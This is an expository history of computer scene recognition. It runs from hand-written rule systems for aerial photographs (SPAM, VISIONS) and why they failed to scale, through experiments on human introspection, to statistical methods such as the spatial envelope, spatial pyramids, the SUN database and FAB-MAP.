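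The results improved only modestly. At Washington National, the hangar areas lost 42 wrong labels but also four correct ones. Harvey and Tambe tried a range of limits and found that the best choice differed between airports. They concluded that several models for particular kinds of airport might work better than one general model.

### From runways to driveways

As SPAM grew, a change to one rule often affected others unexpectedly. McKeown and Harvey therefore built three tools. ISCAN let a user measure objects on a sample photograph and enter rules by answering a series of questions. RULEGEN converted the entries into working rules, and SPATS compared the results with labels that a person had assigned.

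They tested the tools on aerial photographs of suburban housing. No design manual prescribed the layout of these streets, so they took measurements from two photographs. In their rules, a house covers 50 to 150 square metres and is 12 to 18 metres long. Each measurement contributes to a score, and the total determines whether "house" becomes a possible label. Another rule requires houses to be parallel to roads to within 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. Its author gave it a confidence of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, estimating how well it separated right labels from wrong ones.

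The new system needed fewer than half as many rules as the hand-written one for airports:

| Purpose of rules | Airports, by hand | Airports, with RULEGEN | Suburbs, with RULEGEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for single regions | 120 | 54 | 32 |
| Tests on pairs | 304 | 297 | 99 |
| Functional areas | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole-scene models | 50 | 6 | 1 |
| Other control rules | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| General rules for any subject | – | 97 | 97 |
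| Total | 513 | 455 | 230 |

The general rules carried over from airports to suburbs unchanged, and they came to do nearly all the work of forming areas and models. But the airport system still needed 297 tests on pairs, because each test encoded a separate fact about airports. Each new subject would require a new set.

The suburban task was also much easier, with only houses, roads, driveways and grass to identify. McKeown and Harvey ran the system on the two photographs they had measured and a new one. In the new photograph, the segmentation program missed several houses and broke the roads and driveways into pieces, but they still considered the resulting areas quite good, and similar to those of an earlier system at the University of Maryland. The airport version they had rebuilt with RULEGEN matched the original on the airports already tested, but gave mixed results at Dulles, San Francisco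 and Andrews Air Force Base.

### What a list of rules could explain

A rule system can keep a trace of the rules it applied and the regions it applied them to. RULEGEN gave readable names, such as "houses-are-parallel-to-roads", to the tests on pairs, and automatically added rules that recorded what the system did. The Schema System stored the evidence for each label. In one illustration by Draper and colleagues, the entry for a piece of road has scores of 2.1 for colour and 1.8 for texture, and lists the detected lines that make up its painted centre line. Anyone can check the photograph to see whether the centre line is there.

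Such records helped the builders decide what to repair. If the correct label was present with low confidence, as with the missing road line on the left, the schema needed better evidence. If the correct label was absent, as with the barn, the system had never proposed it. A large number of weak, wrong labels meant the search was too broad.

Harvey and Tambe report that SPAM's trace for a typical scene involved between 50,000 and 400,000 rule applications, and that it was extremely difficult to find the one rule responsible for an error. Each application was simple enough to read, but a wrong label could depend on a long chain of them and on geometric calculations that were not written as rules.

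A rule could also appear in the trace without making much difference. When Harvey and Tambe reran SPAM without any of the distance rules for hangars, the area covered by the hangar groups shrank by only about 1% at Moffett Field and 12% at Dulles, because rules about orientation supported many of the same objects. For such an object, SPAM could have correctly applied the rule that a hangar is close to a parking apron, yet it would have grouped the object the same way without that rule. Other objects depended on the distance rules alone.

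The rules worked on regions that the segmentation had already produced, and the trace did not cover that step. The trace could show that a region had the colour of a road, but no rule about roads explained why the region ended where it did. Its boundary depended on peaks in pixel counts, the program's settings and the order in which the program merged small regions. Even the colour score of 2.1 came from comparing the region with ones that someone had marked in other photographs.

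McKeown and Harvey could separate the two sources of error by giving SPAM regions that a person had drawn. If the mistake disappeared, the segmentation had caused it, but this did not show why the segmentation had gone wrong. Suppose a shadow across a runway made the program split the runway into two regions, each too short to count as a runway. The trace would correctly show that both regions had failed the length test, but it would not show that a shadow was the cause.

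## Why the rule systems could not be extended, as seen by 1996

Better image processing might stop a program from splitting a runway at a shadow, but by the mid-1990s it was less clear that it would be enough to make the rule systems work. In *Knowledge-Directed Vision*, Draper, Hanson and Riseman (1996) reviewed the rule systems for photographs, concentrating on their own system, VISIONS, because they could criticise it freely. They concluded that such systems had usually failed, or at best partly succeeded, for two reasons. The procedures that found lines, regions and shapes had been too immature, and nobody had developed a theory of control, a principled way to decide which procedure to run next and on what. Neither reason is a fault in the rules themselves, although much of the evidence in the review suggests that the rules were to blame.

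### A world of about twenty objects

The successes had rested on what Draper and colleagues call a small-world assumption, that the pictures contain only a few kinds of object and the builders know them all in advance. A rule for roads then only has to separate roads from the other things on the list, without capturing what makes something a road. If the other things are sky, grass, trees and houses, "grey, smooth and low in the picture" may be enough, but that rule is no longer enough once the list includes rivers, car parks and slate roofs.

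The tests were also small. In *Image Interpretation by Distributed Cooperative Processes* (1988), Draper, Brolio and colleagues ran VISIONS on nine photographs of two kinds of scene and presented results for three of the nine.

Writing the rules for a knowledge base of about 20 objects took only one and a half person-months. A well-funded laboratory could have afforded to extend it to 1,000 objects, but only if the later objects were as easy to add as the first 20. The work would then have taken 75 person-months, or a little over six years for one person.

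One obstacle was variation within a class. The builders' rule for houses relied on shutters until they came across a house without any. They had to loosen the rule, which then matched more things that were not houses. Draper and colleagues considered splitting "house" into narrower classes, each with a fixed shape and its own strict rule, but saw no natural place to stop, since the splitting might continue down to individual homes.

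Different objects also call for different measurements. Counting the main colours helps with houses, which rarely have more than two, but is nearly meaningless for trees. The best single description of a tree is probably its range of colours together with its leaf texture, except perhaps in autumn. Adding a new object could therefore require a new kind of measurement as well as new numbers.

Another problem was what the review calls interpretation interference, in which new knowledge about one object disrupts the recognition of others. Suppose someone adds the missing schema for barns, which looks for large walls, a sloping roof and few windows. A house photographed from its windowless end now fits "barn" better than "house", so the system mislabels a photograph it used to label correctly, even though the rule for houses hasn't changed.

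Interference was even worse on a traditional blackboard, where any entry could trigger any rule. Partly for this reason, VISIONS gave each schema a private memory. That kept a new schema from reacting to another's unfinished work, but two schemas could still claim the same wall. A system with 20 objects has 190 pairs it might confuse, and one with 1,000 objects has 499,500. Most of these pairs, such as runways and tree trunks, need no test to tell them apart, but if only one in a hundred caused trouble, someone would have to find and fix about 5,000 confusions.

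### Strict rules and loose rules

An example with numbers shows why the house without shutters was a problem. Suppose a rule for houses uses five findings: upright walls, a window, a door, a chimney and shutters. When the picture shows a house, the system reports each finding 90% of the time. When it shows something else, the system still reports each finding 20% of the time, either by mistake or because the object shares that feature, as a barn has a door. Suppose also that the findings are independent, so missing the chimney doesn't make the system more likely to miss the door.

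A strict rule that requires all five findings fires on 0.9⁵ of the houses, or 59%. A loose rule that accepts any three also fires when one or two findings are missing. There are five ways to miss one finding and ten ways to miss two, so the loose rule fires on this share of the houses:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.590 + 0.328 + 0.073 = 0.991

The same sums with 0.2 in place of 0.9, and 0.8 in place of 0.1, give the false alarms. These rise from 0.03% for the strict rule to about 6% for the loose one. That may sound tolerable, but every other category needs a rule as well. If all the rules are equally reliable, the number of false matches per picture grows with the number of wrong categories:

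| Findings required | Fires when right | Fires when wrong | False matches, 20 wrong categories | False matches, 100 wrong categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 59% | 0.03% | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| Any four | 92% | 0.7% | 0.13 | 0.7 |
| Any three | 99% | 5.8% | 1.2 | 5.8 |

With 20 wrong categories, the loose rules produce about one false match per picture, which a rule about context may be able to remove. With 100, about six wrong rules match as well as the right one. Requiring four findings looks like a good compromise when there are fewer categories, but with 1,000 wrong categories it would also produce about seven false matches.

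The findings would not be independent. If the house is far away or the photograph is blurred, the system is likely to miss the window, the door and the shutters together. If all five findings always appeared or disappeared together, the strict and loose rules would both fire on 90% of houses and 20% of everything else. Real findings would fall between that extreme and full independence, so extra findings would help less than they do in the table.

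SPAM, the system for airports, shows the trade-off between finding correct labels and avoiding wrong ones. Harvey and Tambe reran it on Washington National with different distance limits for hangars. The loosest limits doubled the correct labels from 42 to 84 but raised the wrong ones from 209 to 410. The tightest limits reduced the wrong labels to 121 but left only 31 correct ones.

### What fitted weights can do about it

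Both rules count every finding equally. If some findings are stronger evidence than others, a program can do better by giving them different weights and adding up the weights.

Suppose the five findings still appear in 90% of houses and, on average, in 20% of other things, but the average hides a difference. Windows and doors appear falsely only 2% of the time, while walls, chimneys and shutters do so 32% of the time. If the findings are independent, the best weight for each is

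weight = log [ p(1 − q) ÷ q(1 − p) ]

where p is how often the finding appears in houses and q is how often it appears in other things. With natural logarithms, this gives about 6.1 for a window or a door and 3.0 for each of the others, which is close to two points against one. A rule that requires four points out of seven fires on 98.5% of houses and 1.0% of other things. Counting any three findings would catch 99.1% of houses, but with false alarms of 4.1%. So the weights remove about three quarters of the false alarms and lose hardly any houses.

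Weights help when some findings are better evidence than others, so they would not have helped in the earlier example, where all five were equally good. To set them, someone has to measure the differences. A system's builder might guess that a door is better evidence than a chimney, but it is harder to guess that the door deserves twice the weight, and harder still to guess the right weights for 100 categories with overlapping findings. A program can estimate the weights by counting findings in labelled photographs. If two findings usually appear together, fitting all the weights at once can also avoid counting the same evidence twice.

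*Visual Interpretation and Understanding* (Buxton, 1997) describes a broad shift already under way towards probabilities, many of them estimated from example image sequences. Buxton still defended hand-built knowledge, arguing that images alone don't contain enough information for a detailed interpretation. Her successful cases include traffic surveillance, where knowing the expected paths, sizes and speeds of vehicles made tracking much better. The assumption is safe in that small world because very little besides vehicles and pedestrians turns up on a monitored road.

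Draper (1993) had tried using machine learning for a different part of the system. According to *Learning Object Recognition Strategies*, most builders started with an intuition about how to recognise an object, refined it laboriously by trial and error, and often had to start again when the subject changed. Draper's Schema Learning System automated some of that work. A teacher marked the right answer in each training image, such as the position of a tree, and the program learned which procedures to run, in what order, and which results to reject. People still supplied the procedures and the object models.

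Draper demonstrated it on trees and on two university buildings, one of which he represented with a wire-frame model copied from its blueprints. These demonstrations show that a program could learn control, but they provide little evidence about recognising houses in general, because recognising one known building avoids within-class variation.

### What the experts could not tell

Harvey and Tambe were surprised by how little their expert had helped SPAM. Better experts might not have helped more, because there are reasons to doubt that people can report how they recognise things at all.

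In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argued that there are "things that we know but cannot tell", and used faces as an example. We can pick out an acquaintance at a glance, but any description of that person would also fit millions of strangers. The British police had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others.

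Polanyi's other examples are closer to the problem of the missing rules. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until they have practised at the bedside. Classifying insects takes years of experience with specimens. Teachers in these fields have to point at examples and let students work out for themselves what the examples have in common. In Polanyi's view, a student who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not put into words.

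Polanyi accepts that studies of movement can reveal some of what a cyclist or swimmer does, although he thinks they are always incomplete. The cyclist could ride before anyone made such a study, and may even have a completely wrong idea of how riding works. For vision, this suggests that asking people for their rules is a poor method, but it leaves open whether researchers could find the rules by measurement.

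People who can't explain a judgment often give a reason anyway. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied it had mattered.

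In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When the experimenters later asked them to name a detergent, those who had learned this pair were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the average frequency of the expected answer doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

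Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people in this position ask themselves what would plausibly cause such a judgment, as an outsider would, rather than observing their own reasoning. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving subjects a long file on a job applicant. They varied five facts about her, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Subjects judged the applicant and then estimated how much each fact had affected their judgments. Observers who had not seen the file estimated the effects too.

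| Judgment | Subjects' estimates and true effects | Subjects' and observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The figures are correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Subjects correctly explained their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows that a good academic record counts, and observers who hadn't judged anyone were just as accurate. For the other three judgments, the subjects' explanations were worthless but still resembled the observers' guesses.

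These results call for caution. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would matter were no better than the subjects'. They also concede that a shopper might deny the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that their review of earlier research was selective and that subjects may have responded to hints about what the experimenters expected. It also argues that agreement between subjects and observers is a confounded test of whether subjects have access to their own reasoning. Other critics have disputed the statistics of the job-applicant study.

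A sincere explanation can be wrong, so someone building a vision system has to check it against pictures. People's explanations are probably even less reliable for recognition than for choosing stockings. Nisbett and Wilson considered it well established that people have almost no awareness of how they perceive, and thought it would be absurd to ask whether someone had used converging lines to judge depth. A person who says "it's a kitchen because there's a stove" may be offering a sensible theory about kitchens rather than reporting what their visual system did.

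A theory about kitchens could still make a good rule, because a program doesn't have to work as people do. SPAM's rules drew on design manuals and measurements instead of introspection. These are better sources, but no manual describes how kitchens look in photographs. If people have to measure thousands of kitchens to write the rules, they are already doing by hand much of what a fitting procedure does.

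### Three claims that need separate evidence

"There is no rule for recognising a kitchen" can mean that no such rule exists, that nobody can write one, or that nobody can read one.

The claim that no rule exists is false if a rule is any definite procedure for turning pictures into answers. A trained network is such a procedure, since it multiplies and adds fixed numbers in a set order. A person could do the same arithmetic with pencil and paper, but even the simplest weighted sum for one photograph needs 1,440,000 multiplications, which would take about five and a half months at one every ten seconds without a break. To the extent that a network labels kitchens correctly, it is a rule for doing so. No such rule could be perfect, because people disagree about whether some rooms, such as studio flats, count as kitchens.

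The claim that no person can write the rule is much stronger. Anyone could copy out a network's weights, so the claim has to mean that nobody can produce an equally good rule from their knowledge of kitchens, without fitting it to pictures. Two decades of work on photographs, the arithmetic of loose rules, and the experiments on self-report all support this claim. None of this proves it, and people did write useful rules for limited settings.

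A rule is easy to read when it has few parts and each part means something to a person. It matters much less whether a person or a fitting procedure chose the numbers. People wrote every one of SPAM's rules, yet when they found a wrong label they could rarely tell which rule had caused it. The weights in the rule for houses would come from counting, but anyone can read "two points for a window, two for a door, one for each of the others, and four to pass".

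### Were the rules to blame, or the machines?

Blaming the technology of the period was more reasonable than it may look in hindsight. Suppose better image processing had let the system report each finding in 99% of the cases where it was present and 1% of those where it was absent. The loose rule would then have recognised almost every house. Even with 1,000 wrong categories, a false match would have occurred in only about one picture in a hundred. With findings this reliable, the choice between strict and loose rules would hardly have mattered, and fitted weights would have been unnecessary.

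Slow computers also kept the builders from finding out how often their rules failed and from fitting the numbers to enough pictures. SPAM typically needed two to four hours of computing time for one scene, which according to Harvey and Tambe ruled out a thorough search for better rules. At that rate, a test on 1,000 scenes would have taken 83 to 167 days of computing time. VISIONS was slow too.

By 1996, Draper and colleagues thought the problem of immature procedures was largely solved. They said the weak procedures of the 1980s had led researchers to split into ten or twenty subfields, each working on one task, and several of these had since produced good methods. They were especially hopeful about three-dimensional vision through stereo cameras, reconstruction from several views, and sensors that measure distance directly. A program that has the true shape of a surface no longer needs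 to correct for perspective, and it can check whether a wall is really upright.

This hope is hard to reconcile with another argument in the same review, that a program should not need several views or direct measurements of depth because people easily interpret single still photographs. More importantly, measuring depth does not solve the problem of variation within a class, since a ship's galley and a restaurant kitchen also differ in three dimensions.

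Their other diagnosis, that the systems lacked a theory of control, has some merit. An image yields thousands of lines and regions, and Draper and colleagues had warned in 1989 that the number of ways to group them grows explosively. A system that tries groupings in a poor order may never reach the right one. But better control helps only if the system would choose the right answer once it found it. When the barn rule beats the house rule on a windowless wall, the system has already tried both, so better control would not change the result.

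A figure like 90% can reflect either kind of failure. The system may miss shutters because its procedures overlook them or because the house has none. Better image processing fixes only the first problem. If each of the five features is missing from one house in ten, the strict rule still recognises only 59% of houses, even with a perfect detector. Better image processing would also remove only some of the false findings, since a perfect detector will still report the door of a barn.

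One useful test would be to collect the failures and have a person check each photograph for the missing part. In the few failures known from VISIONS, faulty image processing divided the windows and shutters badly, while faulty rules rejected the road line and left the barn unlabelled.

Two larger experiments would have settled more, but neither was possible with seven or nine photographs. The first would have tested the rules on many new photographs, using hand-drawn regions as SPAM's rules had. If the rules had then done well in unfamiliar places, the problem would have been poor image processing. The second would have given hand-written rules and fitted weights the same imperfect measurements and tested both on the same new photographs. If the fitted weights had done much better, the problem would have been how people had combined the evidence.

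Both would still assume that a program must find the windows and doors before it can interpret the picture. Draper and colleagues believed that many kinds of intelligent behaviour need such a detailed description. But they acknowledged that some systems, such as one Dean Pomerleau described in 1993, had successfully turned streams of images directly into actions without one. Perhaps naming a kitchen did not require a list of its contents either.

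## Image statistics replace named objects, 1996–2011

Experiments on human vision suggested that people can recognise a scene without first identifying the objects in it. From the late 1990s, researchers built programs that skipped the search for named objects. People still chose what the programs measured in each picture, but the weight given to each measurement was now learned from labelled photographs.

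### A scene in a fraction of a second

In 1975 the psychologist Mary Potter showed people photographs at up to eight a second and asked them to spot a particular one. People who had been told only what it showed, such as a boat, did almost as well as people who had seen it in advance. To do so, they must have understood the pictures as they went past.

In 1996 Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot showed people new photographs for 20 milliseconds each. The participants had to release a button if a photograph contained an animal, and they were correct about 94% of the time. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a difference in brain activity between pictures with and without animals about 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared.

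In a 2009 study, Michelle Greene and Aude Oliva varied how long people saw each photograph, then showed a patterned image to cut off further processing. People needed between 19 and 67 milliseconds to answer correctly 75% of the time, depending on the question. They needed less time to judge overall properties, such as whether a space was large, than to recognise a mountain or a lake.

These timings leave little time to identify a scene's objects one by one. Oliva and Torralba (2006), in *Building the Gist of a Scene*, add that people grasp a new picture at a glance, however complex it is, whereas listing its objects should take longer for a cluttered kitchen than for an empty beach. But speed alone doesn't rule out the possibility that people recognise scenes by their objects. Thorpe's participants quickly found the object they were looking for, and the brain might recognise several objects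 at once.

Oliva and Torralba (2001), in *Modeling the Shape of the Scene*, cite experiments in which people instantly recognised common surroundings even when the pictures were too blurred for anyone to make out the objects. The chapter *Spatial pyramid matching* describes the corresponding aim for programs, which is to recognise a beach without first finding the sand, water and sky.

### The shape of a space

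To find out what people might use instead of objects, Oliva and Torralba asked 17 people to sort 81 pictures into two groups, then four, then eight. The participants were not allowed to sort by objects or by kind of place, and had to explain each split. At some point, 83% of them mentioned how open the space was, and 77% mentioned whether it was natural or man-made. Oliva and Torralba settled on five properties, which they called the spatial envelope:

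- Naturalness is low where straight vertical and horizontal edges dominate, as in most man-made scenes.
- Openness is high where there is a visible horizon and little in the way.
- Roughness depends on the size of the main elements, from fine leaves to large smooth walls.
- Expansion, used for man-made scenes, is high where parallel lines converge in the distance, as along a street.
- Ruggedness, used for natural scenes, is high where slopes hide the horizon.

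Their program estimated these properties from a grey photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, as follows:

1. Even out the contrast, so that no single part of the picture dominates.
2. At each of 64 overlapping positions on an 8-by-8 grid, apply filters for 12 orientations and five degrees of fineness. A filter's energy is high where the brightness varies at that orientation and fineness. This gives 64 × 60, or 3,840, energies.
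3. Reduce the energies to a few dozen numbers, by keeping the combinations that vary most from picture to picture. This short list is a descriptor, a summary that makes pictures easy to compare.
4. Decide from the descriptor whether the scene is natural or man-made, then estimate its other three properties, each as a weighted sum.
5. Find the labelled pictures with the most similar properties, and choose the most common label among them.

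The weights in step 4 came from examples. For openness, Oliva and Torralba arranged 500 pictures in order from open to closed, and a fitting procedure found the weights that best reproduced the order. The similarity in step 5 depends on only three differences, after scaling the properties to a common range:

distance² = (difference in openness)² + (difference in expansion or ruggedness)² + (difference in roughness)²

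In a photograph taken down a narrow street, the house fronts produce many vertical edges and hide the horizon, so openness is low. The kerbs and rooflines slant towards a common point, so expansion is high. The program labels the photograph "street" without detecting any houses or cars, because most labelled pictures with similar values are streets.

Oliva and Torralba tested eight categories in two groups of four. The natural ones were coast, countryside, forest and mountain, and the man-made ones were highway, street, city close-up and tall building. The program was right 89% of the time in each group, compared with 25% for guessing. When it ignored where in the picture the energies came from, it scored 86%.

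These figures somewhat overstate the program's ability. Observers had picked pictures that were typical of each category and looked alike, and the program never had to choose among all eight categories. It correctly classified 93.5% of about 5,000 new pictures as natural or man-made. If errors at the two stages were unrelated, it would have scored about 83% on all eight categories.

The method did worse at telling indoor scenes from outdoor ones. Its best score on man-made scenes was about 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. Rooms and streets both consist largely of vertical and horizontal edges, so their filter energies are similar. The method couldn't reliably make this distinction, which people find easy, so it was far from being able to recognise specific kinds of room, such as kitchens.

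### Counting visual words

Another approach borrowed an idea from text search, where a program can often identify a document's subject from its words without analysing the sentences. Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce applied this idea to scenes in *Beyond Bags of Features* (2006). Their program cut each photograph into overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels and described the edges in each patch with a list of numbers called a SIFT descriptor. A clustering procedure then sorted patches from the training photographs into 200 groups, so that the patches in each group had similar descriptors.

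Each group of similar patches is called a "visual word", although most have no everyday name. One might consist of patches that are pale above and dark below. To describe a new photograph, the program assigns each patch to its nearest group and counts how often each word occurs. These counts are called a bag of words because they don't record where the patches were, so shuffling the patches would not change them.

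Lazebnik and colleagues restored some of the layout with a spatial pyramid. Their program counts the words in the whole picture, in each quarter and in each sixteenth, which gives 200 × (1 + 4 + 16), or 4,200, counts. To compare two pictures, it takes the smaller of the two counts for each word in each part, and adds these up as matches:

similarity = ¼ × matches in the whole + ¼ × matches in the quarters + ½ × matches in the sixteenths

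Suppose a picture has 100 patches of sky in its top half and 100 patches of sand in its bottom half. Compared with itself, it scores 200. A second picture has the same patches, but with the sand on top. The two bags of words are identical, so there are 200 matches when the whole pictures are compared, but none when the comparison is made within quarters or sixteenths. The similarity drops to 50.

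Lazebnik and colleagues used 15 categories, including the eight from 2001 and several indoor ones, with 100 training pictures for each. They trained a classifier to separate each category from the rest using these similarities. The plain bag of words scored 72.2% and the pyramid 81.1%. Doubling the vocabulary to 400 words raised the plain bag's score only to 74.8%, so adding rough layout helped more than using finer words.

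The pyramid still did not identify the objects that the patches belonged to. For a photograph of a kitchen whose white cabinet doors had dark borders, the closest matches included an office wall covered with white documents in dark frames and a white building with dark window frames. The method correctly classified 99.4% of suburb photographs, but only 68.5% of kitchens and 60.4% of living rooms.

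### Larger tests, lower scores

Some of the success on 15 categories may have had nothing to do with the scenes. In *Recognizing Indoor Scenes* (2009), Quattoni and Torralba pointed out that the size and shape of the original pictures varied with the category. This gave models a shortcut, a clue that predicts the answer in a particular dataset but is not what the test was meant to measure. When they cropped every picture to a square of the same size, the pyramid's score fell to 73.4%. Cropping also removes part of the view, so the shortcut may not account for the whole drop.

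On these cropped pictures, the pyramid averaged 79.1% for outdoor categories and 61.9% for indoor ones. Quattoni and Torralba therefore collected 15,620 pictures of 67 kinds of indoor scene, from bakeries to wine cellars. When they averaged the pictures in each category, most of the resulting images were nearly uniform, because little appeared in the same place from one picture to the next.

In "Recognizing Indoor Scenes" (2009), Ariadna Quattoni and Antonio Torralba argued that some rooms, such as corridors, can be recognised by their overall shape, while others, such as bookshops, are easier to recognise by what is in them. Their program compared a new picture with 331 example scenes, both as a whole and region by region. A region might contain a bed or a lamp, but the program did not name the object. It searched the new picture for a similar patch in roughly the same position, and learned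 from labelled pictures how much weight to give each region and example.

One version, which needed no hand-drawn regions, averaged about 25% accuracy over the 67 categories, compared with 1.5% for guessing. It recognised 63% of church interiors and 24% of kitchens, but none of the offices or jewellery shops. The scores for individual categories are rough because each had only about 20 test pictures.

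Even a perfect list of objects would leave some scenes hard to separate. Xie (2014) observes in *Orientational Pyramid Matching* that classrooms and meeting rooms contain almost the same things. When Xiao, Ehinger and colleagues (2014) compared pictures in *SUN Database* using hand-labelled objects, an indoor market closely matched an archive because both were full of boxes. Bathtubs, however, appeared only in bathrooms, so some objects are excellent evidence when a program can find them.

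The largest test of the period came from an earlier version of the same project. In *SUN Database* (2010), Xiao, Hays and colleagues went through 70,000 dictionary terms and kept those that could replace "place" in a phrase like "I am in a place". Merging synonyms left 899 categories, 397 of which had at least 100 different photographs. They trained programs on 50 photographs per category, using about a dozen kinds of measurement, including filter energies, visual words, colours and straight lines. With all the measurements combined, the programs classified 38% of test photographs correctly.

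They also tested people, who chose from the same 397 categories using a menu with an example photograph for each. Participants scored 58.6% overall, but some had apparently not tried. The 13 most reliable participants scored 68.5%, and one of the researchers who built the collection scored only 70.6%. Many of the remaining errors probably came from categories with blurred boundaries, such as abbey and church, so 100% was not a realistic target.

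| Test | Categories | Guessing | Program | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva and Torralba, 2001 | Two groups of 4 | 25% | 89% | – |
| Lazebnik and colleagues, 2006 | 15 | 6.7% | 81.1% | – |
| Quattoni and Torralba, 2009 | 67, all indoor | 1.5% | About 25% | – |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2010 | 397 | 0.25% | 38% | 68.5% |

Learned features later raised these scores greatly. The programs also differ from row to row, so the table does not show the effect of the tests alone. Comparing a single descriptor's scores on different tests does show it. GIST, a 512-number version of the spatial envelope's measurements, scored 72.9% on the 15 categories and 16.3% on the 397 when Xiao and colleagues tested it in 2014.

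Having more categories explains only part of the fall. Xiao and colleagues also sorted their pictures into 16 broad groups, such as "shops and restaurants". The combined hand-designed measurements scored 56.4% on these, compared with 86.4% on the older 15-category test. The two tests had nearly the same number of possible answers, but each broad group covered much more varied places.

Variation within a class, which had forced the builders of VISIONS to loosen their rule for houses, was therefore still the main difficulty, but it had become easier to address. Researchers could handle an unfamiliar kitchen by adding more labelled pictures of kitchens and refitting the model, rather than rewriting a rule. On the 397 categories, accuracy was still rising as the number of training pictures per category approached 50.

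The program's mistakes also differed from people's. People tended to confuse categories with similar meanings, such as a food court and a fast-food restaurant, while the program could mistake a skatepark for the inside of a van. But the program beat people in some categories that were close in meaning but looked different, such as sandbar and beach.

### Streets full of identical windows

A robot can also use visual words to recognise places, but different places can look alike, a problem called perceptual aliasing. If every house in a city has the same windows, photographs of two different streets may share dozens of visual words. A robot that accepts one such false match while building a map may join two distant streets and ruin the map.

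*FAB-MAP* (Cummins and Newman, 2008) learned which features were common and which occurred together. Cummins and Newman collected 2,800 photographs from 28 kilometres of streets and clustered the local features in them into about 11,000 visual words. For each photograph, the program recorded only whether each word was present.

It then measured how much the presence of one word said about another. The measure is mutual information:

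I(a, b) = sum of p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))]

The sum covers the four cases in which each word is present or absent. It is zero if the words are independent and grows as they become more closely linked. There are far too many combinations of 11,000 words to store a probability for each, so the program kept only the strongest links that joined all the words into a tree, where each word's probability depends on at most one other word.

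One branch linked five words for parts of windows, such as corners and crosspieces. Under the tree, the five were 4,778 times as likely to occur together as they would be if independent. Treating such words as independent would overstate the evidence that two pictures sharing them show the same place. For example, if five words each appear in 10% of pictures, all five would appear together in one picture in 100,000 if they were independent, but in one in ten if they always appeared together because they belonged to the same kind of window. In the second case, sharing all five means little.

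The tree also helps when features disappear. If a change in the light hides one window word, it will probably hide the others too, so the program treats their absence more like one change than five.

To judge a match, the program asks how likely the current view is at the stored place compared with everywhere else:

p(place | view) = p(view | place) × p(place) ÷ p(view)

The last term, p(view), covers both the places on the map and places the robot has never visited. The program estimates the contribution of unvisited places from its 2,800 training photographs. If many of them resemble the current view, p(view) is large and the probability of a match falls.

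Suppose there is one stored candidate, with a prior probability of 10%, and a 90% chance that the robot is somewhere new. The stored place would produce a view like this one with a probability of 0.01. If the view shows ordinary windows that a new place would produce with a probability of 0.002, the probability of a match is

0.1 × 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.002) = 0.36

If the view shows an unusual painted sign, which has a probability of only 0.00001 of appearing in a new place, the same calculation gives 0.99. Only this second match is convincing, although the stored place fits the view equally well in both cases.

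Cummins and Newman tested the program on two routes of about two kilometres each in areas it had not trained on. One passed a medieval cloister with identical arches and a long uniform wall, while the other followed busy roads. The researchers accepted only matches with a probability of at least 0.99, and none of these were false. At that threshold, the program found 48% of the possible matches on the first route and 37% on the second. A robot takes many images each time it returns to a street, so these rates were enough to detect almost every return.

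A version that treated words as independent but still compared the view with the training photographs found 40% and 31%, so the tree brought a moderate gain. A version that also replaced this comparison with a cruder estimate based on an "average place" found 33% and 16%.

The program could match two pictures that shared only 8% of their words and reject two that shared 46%. Its results depended on the training photographs, though. These contained no iron railings, so the program had not learned that the many features of a railing occur together, and it gave two different places with railings a high probability of being the same. It made a similar error when the same truck appeared in two places. Neither false match reached a probability of 0.99. Cummins and Newman (2010) reported that a faster version ran over a 1,000-kilometre route and updated its estimate in 14 milliseconds on average.

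### Looking up a location

FAB-MAP needed a stored picture of the same street. In 2008 James Hays and Alexei Efros tried to locate photographs taken anywhere on Earth, often without a stored picture of the same place. Their system, Im2GPS, searched more than six million internet photographs with recorded locations for those most similar to a new photograph, and used their coordinates to estimate where it was taken.

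The measurements, much like those used for scene recognition, included colours, textures, the angles and lengths of straight lines, and a rough map of the ground, upright surfaces and sky. Nobody gave the program a description of Portuguese houses, but if photographs of white walls and red roofs came mostly from southern Europe, it would place similar pictures there. A tropical beach could match beaches on several continents, so the program could also return several likely locations instead of one.

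On a test set of 237 photographs, the closest match was within 200 kilometres of the true location about 16% of the time. This was many times the rate for guessing, though later systems do far better. The result showed that a large enough collection of photographs could replace written knowledge about regions, but it did not show which regional differences the program had detected.

### What people could still check

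The fitted weights of the spatial envelope were still fairly easy to interpret. For man-made scenes, horizontal edges raised the openness score and vertical edges lowered it, which is a rule a person could have written. Both vertical and horizontal edges lowered the naturalness score, which explains why the program often mistook forests of upright trunks for man-made scenes.

Oliva and Torralba could also mark which parts of a photograph raised or lowered the program's estimate of a property, producing an early attribution map. For the version without layout, the map's values add up to the estimate, apart from a constant, so the map is an exact account of the calculation. It shows that the areas containing the tree trunks lowered the naturalness score, but it doesn't identify the objects in those areas.

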